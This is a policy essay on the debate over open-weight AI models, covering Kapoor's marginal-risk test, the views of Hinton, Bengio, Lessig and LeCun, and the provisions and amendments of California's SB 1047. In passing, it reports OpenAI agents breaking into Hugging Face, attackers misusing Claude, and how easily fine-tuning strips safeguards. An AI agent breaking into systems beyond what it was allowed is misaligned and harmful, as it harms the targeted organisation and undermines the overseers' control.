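Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, and his co-authors proposed a way to assess the risk that open models add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Kapoor explained the method on TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor* (2024). An assessor first specifies the threat, then estimates how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then provides evidence of what open models add, estimates how easily defenders could deal with the addition, and states the assumptions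 behind each step. A study showing that a model can explain something dangerous fails the test if a search engine would have explained it too.

Kapoor discussed two cases on the programme, the biological risk of language models and sexual images of people who have not consented. The images are the clearer case, because open image models let people make them privately, in quantity and without skill, and no company can refuse the request. For biological weapons, the evidence at the time was weak. In a RAND study from January 2024, teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The nuclear comparison fits biological weapons best, but the test showed no clear extra danger there. It did show a clear extra danger from the images, whose harm is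 serious but not comparable to a bomb's.

Hinton's side can fairly reply to the RAND result that small experiments cannot detect small chances of enormous harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 0.10% chance of carrying out an attack that kills a million people, and that released weights raise this to 0.12%. The marginal risk is then 0.0002 × 1,000,000, or 200 expected deaths, but no study with a few dozen teams could tell the two chances apart. A null result should lower estimates of the danger, but it can't bring them near zero.

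Also, if officials compare each new model with the open models already available, every release may look harmless. Ten releases that each raise the danger by 5% over the one before raise it by 63% in total. An assessor can avoid this by fixing the baseline at an earlier date, but then has to explain why a company should be held responsible for abilities that its competitors have already released.

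The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, adopted the marginal-risk approach in the study that President Biden's 2023 order had called for. Its report of 30 July 2024 found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, test models against warning signs and be ready to act. Both opponents and supporters of regulation could quote the report in their favor. Its conclusions were reasonable given the evidence on the models of mid-2024, when Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was a week old, but they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

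### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, described biology tests in which experts preferred a new OpenAI model's plans to those of people with doctorates 72% of the time. That edition appeared in January 2025. According to the second edition, in February 2026, several developers had added safeguards to their new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is a cautious standard, and it leaves open how often a novice would succeed in a laboratory. These were mostly closed models, whose developers could add safeguards and keep them in place. Once an open model reaches the same level, its developer will have the same concern but no way to keep safeguards in place.

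The best-documented cybersecurity case of 2025 involved a closed model. Anthropic reported in November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Critics of Hinton's view can rightly point out that keeping the weights closed did not stop the attackers. His supporters can rightly reply that Anthropic noticed the attack, closed the accounts and warned the victims, none of which it could have done if the group had been running downloaded weights on its own machines. The case suggests that open weights are more dangerous mainly because the developer can't detect misuse or respond to it.

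Developers have since tried to make weights safer to release by keeping certain dangerous facts out of a model's training, which leaves less for anyone to recover later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks. They still lacked the filtered knowledge after further training on as many as 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, a much better result than earlier safeguards had achieved. But at the prices used above, the chip time for that much training on a model this small costs less than $20, so the result shows resistance to casual tampering and does not establish what a well-funded group could do. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone supplied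 it.

Hacking skill is harder to filter out. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. It then failed twice as many tasks, but still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. The filtering probably had a limited effect because breaking into software draws on the same understanding of code as writing and repairing it. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so others could also try to train the missing material back in.

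Some makers of open-weight models now accept much of Hinton's argument. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that had just released two such models, concedes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that "release is irreversible" and that the risks of misuse are real. It proposes to test each model, release models in stages so that defenders can prepare, and study whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. The Kimi result suggests that this separation will be hardest in cybersecurity, where dangerous and useful skills overlap most. Because the company has a commercial interest in showing that open release can be safe, its concessions are better evidence than its optimism.

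### Lessig and Bengio

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, reached a conclusion close to Hinton's despite his history of supporting openness. He founded Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work freely, and once sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, an interview from around mid-2024, he described an open-weight model as "a bomb that you're making available for free", with no sure way to defuse it. He called it "obviously fallacious" to argue that openness would make AI safer because it had made earlier software safer, and said nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb. He said one could believe in Linux without wanting to open every risk to the world.

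Lessig is not an expert on neural networks, and when he gave the interview he was representing a group of OpenAI whistleblowers. His remark mattered because critics can't easily accuse a champion of free software of disliking openness. But his position was more moderate than the word "bomb" suggests. He thought current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, though future ones might. He also said open-source projects were the only way AI would become accessible in the developing world. He wanted chips with built-in switches that could shut down a dangerous model, safeguards that people could not strip from released weights, and better methods of control. With those in place, he said, "maybe you wouldn't worry".

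Bengio's position has the same conditional form but is more useful to a legislator because it includes a procedure. He has argued that openness has done far more good than harm so far, that this could change once models are capable enough, and that developers should not be the only ones to decide when it has. Under the narrower of his two proposals to the Senate, a developer could release a model as openly as it liked if the model passed tests for dangerous abilities. Hinton's statement that releasing large models is crazy gives developers no test to pass. Bengio's position also takes better account of the evidence, because a regulator could permit a model that adds nothing to existing dangers and stop one that does. Its weakness is that the tests might miss an ability that someone later brings out by fine-tuning.

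### What the comparison implies for policy

Taken literally, the Radio Shack line implies a ban, since no government would license a shop to sell nuclear weapons. The comparison to fissile material suggests graduated rules, because governments control uranium according to how enriched it is. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power stations use fuel with 3% to 5%, and the controls tighten sharply above 20%. A similar law for AI would leave small models alone, put conditions on more capable ones and forbid the release of the most dangerous. But laboratories can measure enrichment, and neither compute nor capability tests measure a model's danger as well.

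The comparison also applies to companies that do not release their weights. If weights are like fissile material, a thief who copies them from a closed laboratory does as much damage as a company that gives them away, so a legislator who accepts Hinton's reasoning should require strong security at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as restraint from Meta. Hinton doubts that countries could monitor one another's development of AI, but an open release is public and therefore far easier to detect than secret training. The difficulty is stopping a release in a country that does not object to it. According to Daily Baltic, Russell suggests that manufacturers build into chips a security lock that users could not remove, much like the switch Lessig wanted. This would move control from the weights to the hardware, which can be counted, but it would not affect chips already in use.

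Hinton has not specified these details. He made his plainest request in Toronto in February 2024, when he urged regulators to close off "big models" without saying how big. The headline of the report described this as a call for a ban. His other requests concern the companies that build the models. In 2023 he wanted governments to force them to work hard on checking safety during development, and in 2025 he said he would take back his criticism of OpenAI's Sam Altman if the company devoted 30% of its computing power to safety research. SB 1047, the California bill he supported, set conditions on developers and did not ban open release.

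## LeCun's case for open weights and for regulating uses

LeCun wanted lawmakers to regulate uses of AI well before Meta released its first Llama model. In July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he told the news agency AFP that he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). He has since argued that laws aimed at models would make developers responsible for what other people do with them, so developers would stop publishing weights. Start-ups and universities would then lose the models they work with, he says, and a few companies would control what everyone else learns through AI.

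### Rules for applications

LeCun later told Wired that he saw no sense in regulating AI research and development, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued for such a view at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it harms nobody until someone uses it. Because it is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, its maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. The only way to prevent misuse, he says, is to deny outsiders direct access to the model, so a law requiring models to be safe would in effect require developers to keep them closed.

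Howard would regulate high-risk applications and hold those most responsible for harm liable. He would also require disclosure from anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect the infrastructure. If someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, for example, he would have governments secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

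A start-up founder who supported SB 1047 objected in the Los Angeles Times (2024) that cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons are already illegal, so another law against them would add little and a way to prevent the harm was still needed. Howard's example of securing DNA printers partly answers this objection, because it is also a form of prevention. But securing equipment works best when an attacker needs something scarce. Hackers can target almost every computer in use, and nobody can secure them all in advance.

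Rules on uses are also hard to enforce once the weights are public. At Davos in January 2025, the journalist Ina Fried told LeCun that Meta had no real way to enforce its acceptable-use policy for Llama. He answered that Meta fine-tuned and attacked its models before release, then conceded that "there is a limit to how well that works", according to the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. A government can inspect a bank's loan software or a hospital's diagnostic system, but it can't see what someone does with downloaded weights at home. LeCun's approach therefore suits lending, hiring and medicine much better than it suits the crimes that worried Hinton and Bengio.

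LeCun's favourite comparison, between AI and jetliners, weakens his case for regulating uses. In July 2025 he said that AI would become as safe as jetliners through decades of patient engineering. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, pointed out that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval, but that chatbots don't because their risk of major harm is small (Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). However, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies engines separately from finished aeroplanes, so a company that makes only a component still answers to the regulator.

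LeCun's side can reply that an engine has one job, so engineers can define failure and test for it, whereas a language model has millions of possible jobs. This is a sound reason to doubt that regulators could certify a model as safe for everything, but a weaker reason to oppose testing for a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. LeCun's answer to Thompson about those dangers depended on the risk being small, a judgment that new evidence could change.

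### Liability and the decision to release

At Davos, LeCun said that fear of extinction had led governments to adopt rules that made distributing open-source AI "essentially illegal". No major law banned it at the time, so he must have meant the practical effect of the rules. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), explained that effect. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool can't prevent every harmful use, so if the law makes it liable for harmful uses, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make such tools.

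The same liability risk threatens a small developer more than a large one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $500 million judgment. Meta would hardly notice the expected cost of $500,000. A research coalition with a budget of $20 million could be destroyed by the judgment, and an insurer would have no history of claims from which to set a premium. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also train large models, and that these are indispensable for understanding the technology.

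The strength of LeCun's argument depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, which applies even to developers who take care, he is probably right that few would publish a powerful model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, said his bill was much narrower. California could sue only if a developer had failed to test its model or take steps against catastrophic risk and a catastrophe then followed, so a careful developer would have a defence.

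But reasonable care is hard to define for an open model. If anyone can remove the safeguards for a few hundred dollars, a court might decide that the only reasonable precaution was to keep the weights private. A developer's lawyers would anticipate this and might advise against release even under a negligence rule. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by specifying which tests and precautions are enough, but that would bring back the detailed rules on models that LeCun wanted to avoid.

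A new European product liability directive divides the responsibility differently. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, it makes software producers strictly liable to people injured by defective software. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's responsibility. A university that gives away a model would probably be exempt, but a company that does so to help its other products might not be. Courts have yet to decide whether the exemption covers a model like Llama.

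### Who depends on open weights

While opposing SB 1047, LeCun predicted that without open models there would be no academic research on large models, and that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die" (Lovely, 2024, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). Lovely answers that the bill covered only models costing at least $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford. He addresses the direct burden on start-ups but misses part of LeCun's point, since a start-up can depend on a $100 million model that someone else trained and gave away.

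Many people do use open-weight models. LeCun told the UN Security Council in December 2024 that people had downloaded Llama models 650 million times since mid-2023 and had published 85,000 models derived from them (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2024). The download count is a poor measure of the number of users, because one developer may download a model many times and automated systems do so constantly. The derived models are better evidence of use, because someone had to modify each one.

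Other data suggest that most businesses would survive without open weights. The venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that open models handled 13% of companies' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and found that closed models handled about 80% of the text in 2025 at around six times the price of open ones. At that ratio, a start-up that pays $60,000 a month for a closed model could pay $10,000 for an open one. Losing that option would ruin some companies but only inconvenience others. It could also raise the price of closed models, which would face less competition.

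Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, describe the companies with the most to lose. American firms that make coding and legal tools build on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, because they can't afford what Anthropic and OpenAI charge. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that running a model on the company's own infrastructure keeps its data in-house. These examples, chosen by two advocates of openness, show that some companies depend on open-weight models but not the extent of that dependence.

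LeCun predicted to the Senate in 2023 that open release would help America develop foundation models faster than its adversaries could build on them. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and American start-ups were building on them, which counts against that prediction. When Thompson raised the use of Llama by the Chinese company DeepSeek, LeCun replied that Meta had learned from DeepSeek in return, and that secrecy would only delay rivals while slowing the West down. This is a reasonable case for shared progress, but in it LeCun no longer promised an American lead. Because start-ups can use Chinese models, a ban on American releases wouldn't immediately leave them without models, though it would make them more dependent on China.

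Open models are useful to these firms because they are nearly as good as closed ones. On a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best closed model's lead over the best open one shrank from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged closed ones by about three months on average, and the best open models were still some months behind at the end of 2026. This short lag strengthens LeCun's economic argument, but it also means that a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon appear in an open model that nobody can withdraw.

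LeCun is right about academic research that examines a model's internal calculations or alters its weights. Researchers can't do either with a closed model, because they can only send prompts to it through the company's servers. Universities can sometimes train their own models instead. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the rental prices used earlier for a model of that size, the chip time would cost about $8.75 million. A rich country's research budget could cover that, but it isn't enough to train a frontier model, and many safety questions concern frontier models.

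### Control of what people learn

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through closed AI is "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects people to replace search engines with AI assistants and to get nearly all their information through them. Every assistant has some bias, because its makers choose the training data and decide which answers to reward. If three or four companies supplied all the assistants, their biases would shape public opinion everywhere. He told TIME in January 2024 that people need diverse assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press.

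Howard also argues that people inside a company can use the full model for anything, while its customers get only what a restricted service allows. If AI becomes very powerful, that advantage will too, and people who want it will try to buy, steal or train a model of their own. He warns that a licensing system would leave the full technology with rich organisations and thieves, and would give people a reason to try to capture the licensing board.

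But there are other ways to limit concentration. Democracies protect a diverse press with competition law, limits on ownership and public broadcasters, and governments could adapt all three for AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed SB 1047 alongside LeCun, described something like a public broadcaster for AI to the Security Council minutes after he spoke. She wanted governments to pay for a well-resourced public AI sector, citing an American pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and government data, and proposed an international research institute. Bengio's licence-holders with public duties would also serve to limit concentration.

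LeCun's supporters can answer that these remedies are slow and mostly national. An American competition case takes years and does nothing for a reader in Morocco, whereas anyone can download a model's open weights today. Yet large companies keep much of their power even when they publish weights. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and a company can publish one model while keeping a better one for itself. Meta also reaches billions of people through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and publishing Llama gave nobody else that audience. LeCun told Thompson that he expected one or two open platforms to dominate, alongside two or three closed ones. The diversity he wants would have to come from the people who adapt those platforms, and an adapted model retains much of its original training.

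### Languages and countries

Most governments can't pay for a frontier model, and they have two reasons to want one they can alter: companies have little commercial incentive to perfect an assistant for a small or poor language community, and a foreign supplier can end the service. LeCun told the Security Council that many governments would find it unacceptable for a handful of companies to control their citizens' "digital diet". Vaughan-Nichols reported that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with LeCun at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026.

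The risk of losing access became real that month when, according to Lambert and Xu, the US government barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A hospital in Madrid with downloaded weights would have been unaffected. This is the best single piece of evidence for LeCun's sovereignty argument, since neither customizing a closed model nor negotiating a better contract would have preserved access.

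Open weights don't guarantee independence either. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 denied people and companies based in the European Union the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Someone who already has a model can keep using it, but it will become outdated, and getting the next version depends on a foreign company's willingness to share it. Running it also takes chips, which few countries make. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, could switch between foreign suppliers but still depended on them. It built versions of its model for South-East Asian languages on Llama and on Google's Gemma, then in November 2025 released one based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

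LeCun's remedy is for countries to train a model together. His Project Tapestry, which he described in June 2026, would let each participant train on its own data and computers and share only "parameter vectors", meaning lists of weights (Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). In the simplest version of this technique, federated averaging, everyone starts with the same weights and trains a separate copy. A coordinator then combines the copies,

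new weights = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ,

where wₖ is participant k's weights, nₖ the amount of text it used and n the total. The participants start again from the result and repeat the process many times.

A country's archives never leave its territory, though specialists can sometimes recover traces of training data from shared weights. Small languages would have little influence under the formula, because a country that supplies 1% of the text has 1% of the influence on each average. Such a country would probably still need to fine-tune the finished model or persuade the others to give it more weight. Tapestry held its first workshop in May 2026 and has not yet shown that it can match a frontier company.

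### Openness and security

LeCun says that open-source software has historically been more secure than closed software because more people examine it and fix the bugs sooner. Thompson asked whether two years of open AI models had produced any evidence of this. LeCun pointed to the software that runs the internet and to academic safety studies that needed access to a model's weights. The studies are the better evidence, because nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading 70 billion numbers the way programmers read source code line by line.

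He also expects defenders to stay ahead if everyone has the technology. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," he told TIME, and compared the good AIs to police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which the good AIs would not have if models were open. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere, an example that weakens his argument, and then called guns a much bigger danger to them than AI.

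LeCun doesn't regard advanced AI as an existential threat, because he expects people to set its goals and build in guardrails it must obey. His policy case depends on this premise, since a serious chance of extinction could outweigh all the benefits of openness.

His case also depends on today's models giving criminals little help. At Davos he called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because users can get round their training, but said this wasn't particularly dangerous because the models weren't particularly smart. In June 2026 he still thought they weren't, except in mathematics and coding. The exception for coding is awkward for his argument because hackers need that skill, and a month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

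### Meta's interest in Llama

Meta had sound business reasons to give Llama away. It earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so a free model cost it few sales, whereas giving away a model would have undercut OpenAI's main product. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that open software often becomes an industry standard, and that Meta can more easily bring other companies' innovations into its own products when they build on its technology (TIME). Llama's licence also protected Meta's business by requiring its largest rivals, those with more than 700 million monthly users, to ask for permission to use the model.

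These motives explain why Meta spent the money, but they don't make LeCun's arguments false. There is also evidence that he wasn't simply repeating Meta's position. He said in 2025 that he had been one of several vocal advocates inside Meta for releasing Llama, and his laboratory had published around 1,000 research projects over 11 years. He made his 2021 remark to AFP before Llama existed, though he already worked for a company that stood to gain from light regulation.

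Meta's commitment to open weights proved weaker than LeCun's. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns. In December Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a model it might keep closed and sell, and in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Llama users had depended on a company whose reasons for openness could change, a position close to the dependence on closed suppliers that LeCun had warned about.

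LeCun kept his position and, if anything, hardened it. In 2023, as Meta's witness, he told the Senate that not every model could or should be open. In December 2024 he told the UN Security Council that foundation models "must be free and open source", and in June 2026, after leaving Meta, he compared limits on access to "medieval obscurantism". He also said then that he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to back a shared global model, but the idea "didn't quite fly". He is now chief science advisor to the AI Alliance, the nonprofit behind Tapestry (Richardson, 2026, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*). Tapestry's participants include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell more chips when more organisations run their own models. Nvidia has also invested in LeCun's company.

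## What SB 1047 required and how it was amended

California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers of the largest models before anyone used the models, an approach LeCun had argued against since 2021. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The text changed several times before it passed, so a criticism that was accurate in July might not apply to the version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

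### Covered models and critical harms

In that final version, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. At the rental price used earlier, $2 for 1.44 × 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so the two thresholds were close together. If computing became 28% cheaper, a model could exceed the compute threshold but cost too little to be covered.

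A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would update both compute thresholds every year. It could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

The bill's duties were meant to prevent critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act would be a crime when a person did it intentionally or recklessly. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

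Two exclusions resembled the marginal-risk test. A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if other software caused it and the covered model did not materially contribute.

### What developers owed

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which was a plan for managing the model's risks. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later changes such as fine-tuning, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer chose the tests and safeguards but had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish it. The developer could redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public, but the attorney general could demand the full text.

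Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance.

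From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign an annual statement. The developer would have 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as a theft of weights that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

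Employers could not prevent employees from reporting violations to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers. It also covered warnings about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law.

Under the bill, only the attorney general and employees who suffered retaliation could sue a developer. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also seek damages or an injunction, and the bill did not explicitly require harm to occur first.

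### The amendments

The March version of the bill, which California's Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *SB 1047* (2024), also covered models that used less computation but could be expected to perform as well. By June, Wiener had dropped that test and added the $100 million minimum to exempt start-ups.

The spring versions also exempted a model from most duties if its developer determined, before training, that it would not have hazardous capabilities. The California Legislature's April text required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such capabilities, and a later draft changed this to "provide reasonable assurance". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which opposed the bill, described the exemption as a duty to guarantee that nobody could misuse the model. This was overstated, because a developer that could not claim the exemption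 could still train the model and accept the duties.

The California Chamber of Commerce had a better objection, that a developer can't test a model that does not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this complaint in *SB 1047* (2024) and removed the exemption in June, so every covered model came under the full set of duties. Some of the committee's other changes made the bill stricter. It made audits compulsory, turned a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models into a prohibition, and closed a loophole that would have let a developer escape its duties by copying its own model onto another machine.

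Most of the later amendments relaxed the bill, and many followed requests from Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to hold developers responsible after a catastrophe instead of enforcing standards beforehand. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that its own safety policy had proved ambiguous when first applied to a product. On 2 August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the whole approach, but several of its points about the wording were sound.

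Wiener announced most of the resulting changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the July text with the final text.

| Subject | July text | Final text | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Andreessen Horowitz |
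| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Compliance reports | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no perjury clause | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Penalties before harm | Available | Only for an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Fine-tuned model becomes a covered model | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
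| Shutdown duty | All covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls | Chamber of Commerce, Andreessen Horowitz |

The amended bill replaced an unfamiliar phrase with "reasonable care," the ordinary standard in negligence law. The final text listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models.

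The shutdown amendment changed less than one might expect from the debate over it. Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that the July text applied the shutdown duty to "a covered model" without saying who had to control it. But that text classed an unmodified copy as a "covered model derivative", and the duty applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them. Downloaded copies were therefore probably exempt already, and the final wording made the exemption clear.

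Anthropic had also asked for 15 days to report incidents, narrower whistleblower protection and no duty on cloud companies to identify customers, but it did not get these changes. On 21 August it told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that some advocates called the amended bill watered down.

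### One open release and two fine-tuned versions

Suppose company A trains a model with a trillion weights and publishes the weights. Company B fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens, and company C fine-tunes it on six trillion. Assuming the same rental price as before, the final text would have treated them as follows.

| Company | Tokens | Operations | Computing cost | Position under SB 1047 |
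|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 trillion | 2.0 × 10^26 | $275 million | Developer of a covered model |
| B | 1 billion | 6.0 × 10^21 | $8,300 | No duties |
| C | 6 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | $50 million | Developer of a new covered model |

A owes the full set of duties. Before publishing the weights, it must consider what others might do with the model, because its protocol must cover fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. After publishing them, it does not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

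B has no duties under the bill, which Calvin says was the purpose of the $10 million minimum. But the drafting was careless. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so B's version was arguably neither a covered model nor a derivative. A could have argued that the bill didn't cover harm from B's version, but the argument would have been weak, since A's own model would still have helped to enable the harm and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally.

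C needs its own protocol, tests and audits. A keeps some responsibility for C's version, because A's protocol must also address the chance that someone will use its model to create another dangerous covered model. A fourth company that spent between $10 million and about $42 million on fine-tuning would stay below the compute threshold and have no obligations under the bill. Its version would count as a derivative of A's model.

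Suppose a criminal uses B's version to attack California's power grid and causes $700 million of damage. The attorney general could sue A if A had neglected one of its duties, for instance by testing carelessly, and its model had materially enabled the attack. A could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, or that an ordinary person could have found the same information elsewhere. The penalty for a first violation would be at most $27.5 million, but damages could be far higher. The bill voided any licence terms that would pass this liability to B.

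The attorney general could not sue B under the bill. The bill left ordinary law in place, so the victims could still sue A, B or the criminal, though they would have to prove their case against each. If the criminal had used C's version, the attorney general could sue C for its own failures, and possibly A if A had broken its duties and its release had materially enabled the attack.

### Bans, permits and prison

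The bill did not ban open weights. The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* explained that a developer could open-source a covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it was safe enough. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of 2024 were at about a tenth of the compute threshold, so the bill would not have affected any open model then available.

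Representative Zoe Lofgren argued in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse, and that developers would therefore stop releasing open models. Misuse alone would not have made the developer liable under the final text. Her prediction that developers would stop releasing open models is harder to dismiss, because the final text left unclear what reasonable care means for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

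The Assembly committee noticed this difficulty in June. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4, by comparison, had trained on 13 trillion tokens. Yet the original developer was responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with almost a third of the threshold computation. The committee doubted that developers could meet this requirement and let the state revise the threshold from 2027, but a lower threshold would not have helped A with a version like B's.

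This hardly mattered for a model with no dangerous abilities. If a model could give real help with a biological weapon and only its trained refusals prevented it, the developer would have struggled to justify publishing the weights. The bill might have effectively banned publishing the weights of such models, which is close to the narrower of Bengio's two proposals to the Senate in 2023. Most of the legal doubt concerned models between these extremes, whose tests gave unclear results.

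Other clauses also suited closed models better. A court would compare A's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, many of them closed. The bill also required annual statements for as long as the model remained in public use, so A might have had to file them indefinitely. The shutdown duty, by contrast, was a bigger worry for customers of closed models. Kohler reports that Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, feared people would not build on models that a developer might have to switch off. Under the final text, a customer using A's servers could lose access this way, but someone running a downloaded copy could not.

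The bill did not require permission to release a model either. A developer had up to 30 days after release to send its first compliance statement, and no official had to approve it. The June version came closer to a permit system, because from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release. The final text replaced this with annual audits. The attorney general could still try to stop a release, a power that Anthropic called "a vector for overreach", but would have had to persuade a judge. Calvin points out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

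The claim about jail had some basis until August. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* warned that developers could go to jail for perjury if they misrepresented a model's capabilities. That was accurate for a deliberate lie, but it did not justify other opponents' stronger claim that founders could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. In its August letter, the firm accepted that perjury requires a person to know the facts, but argued that executives would be swearing to guesses about uncertain risks and might list every imaginable danger to protect themselves. The objection was reasonable, and Wiener removed the perjury clause. Existing law against filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied.

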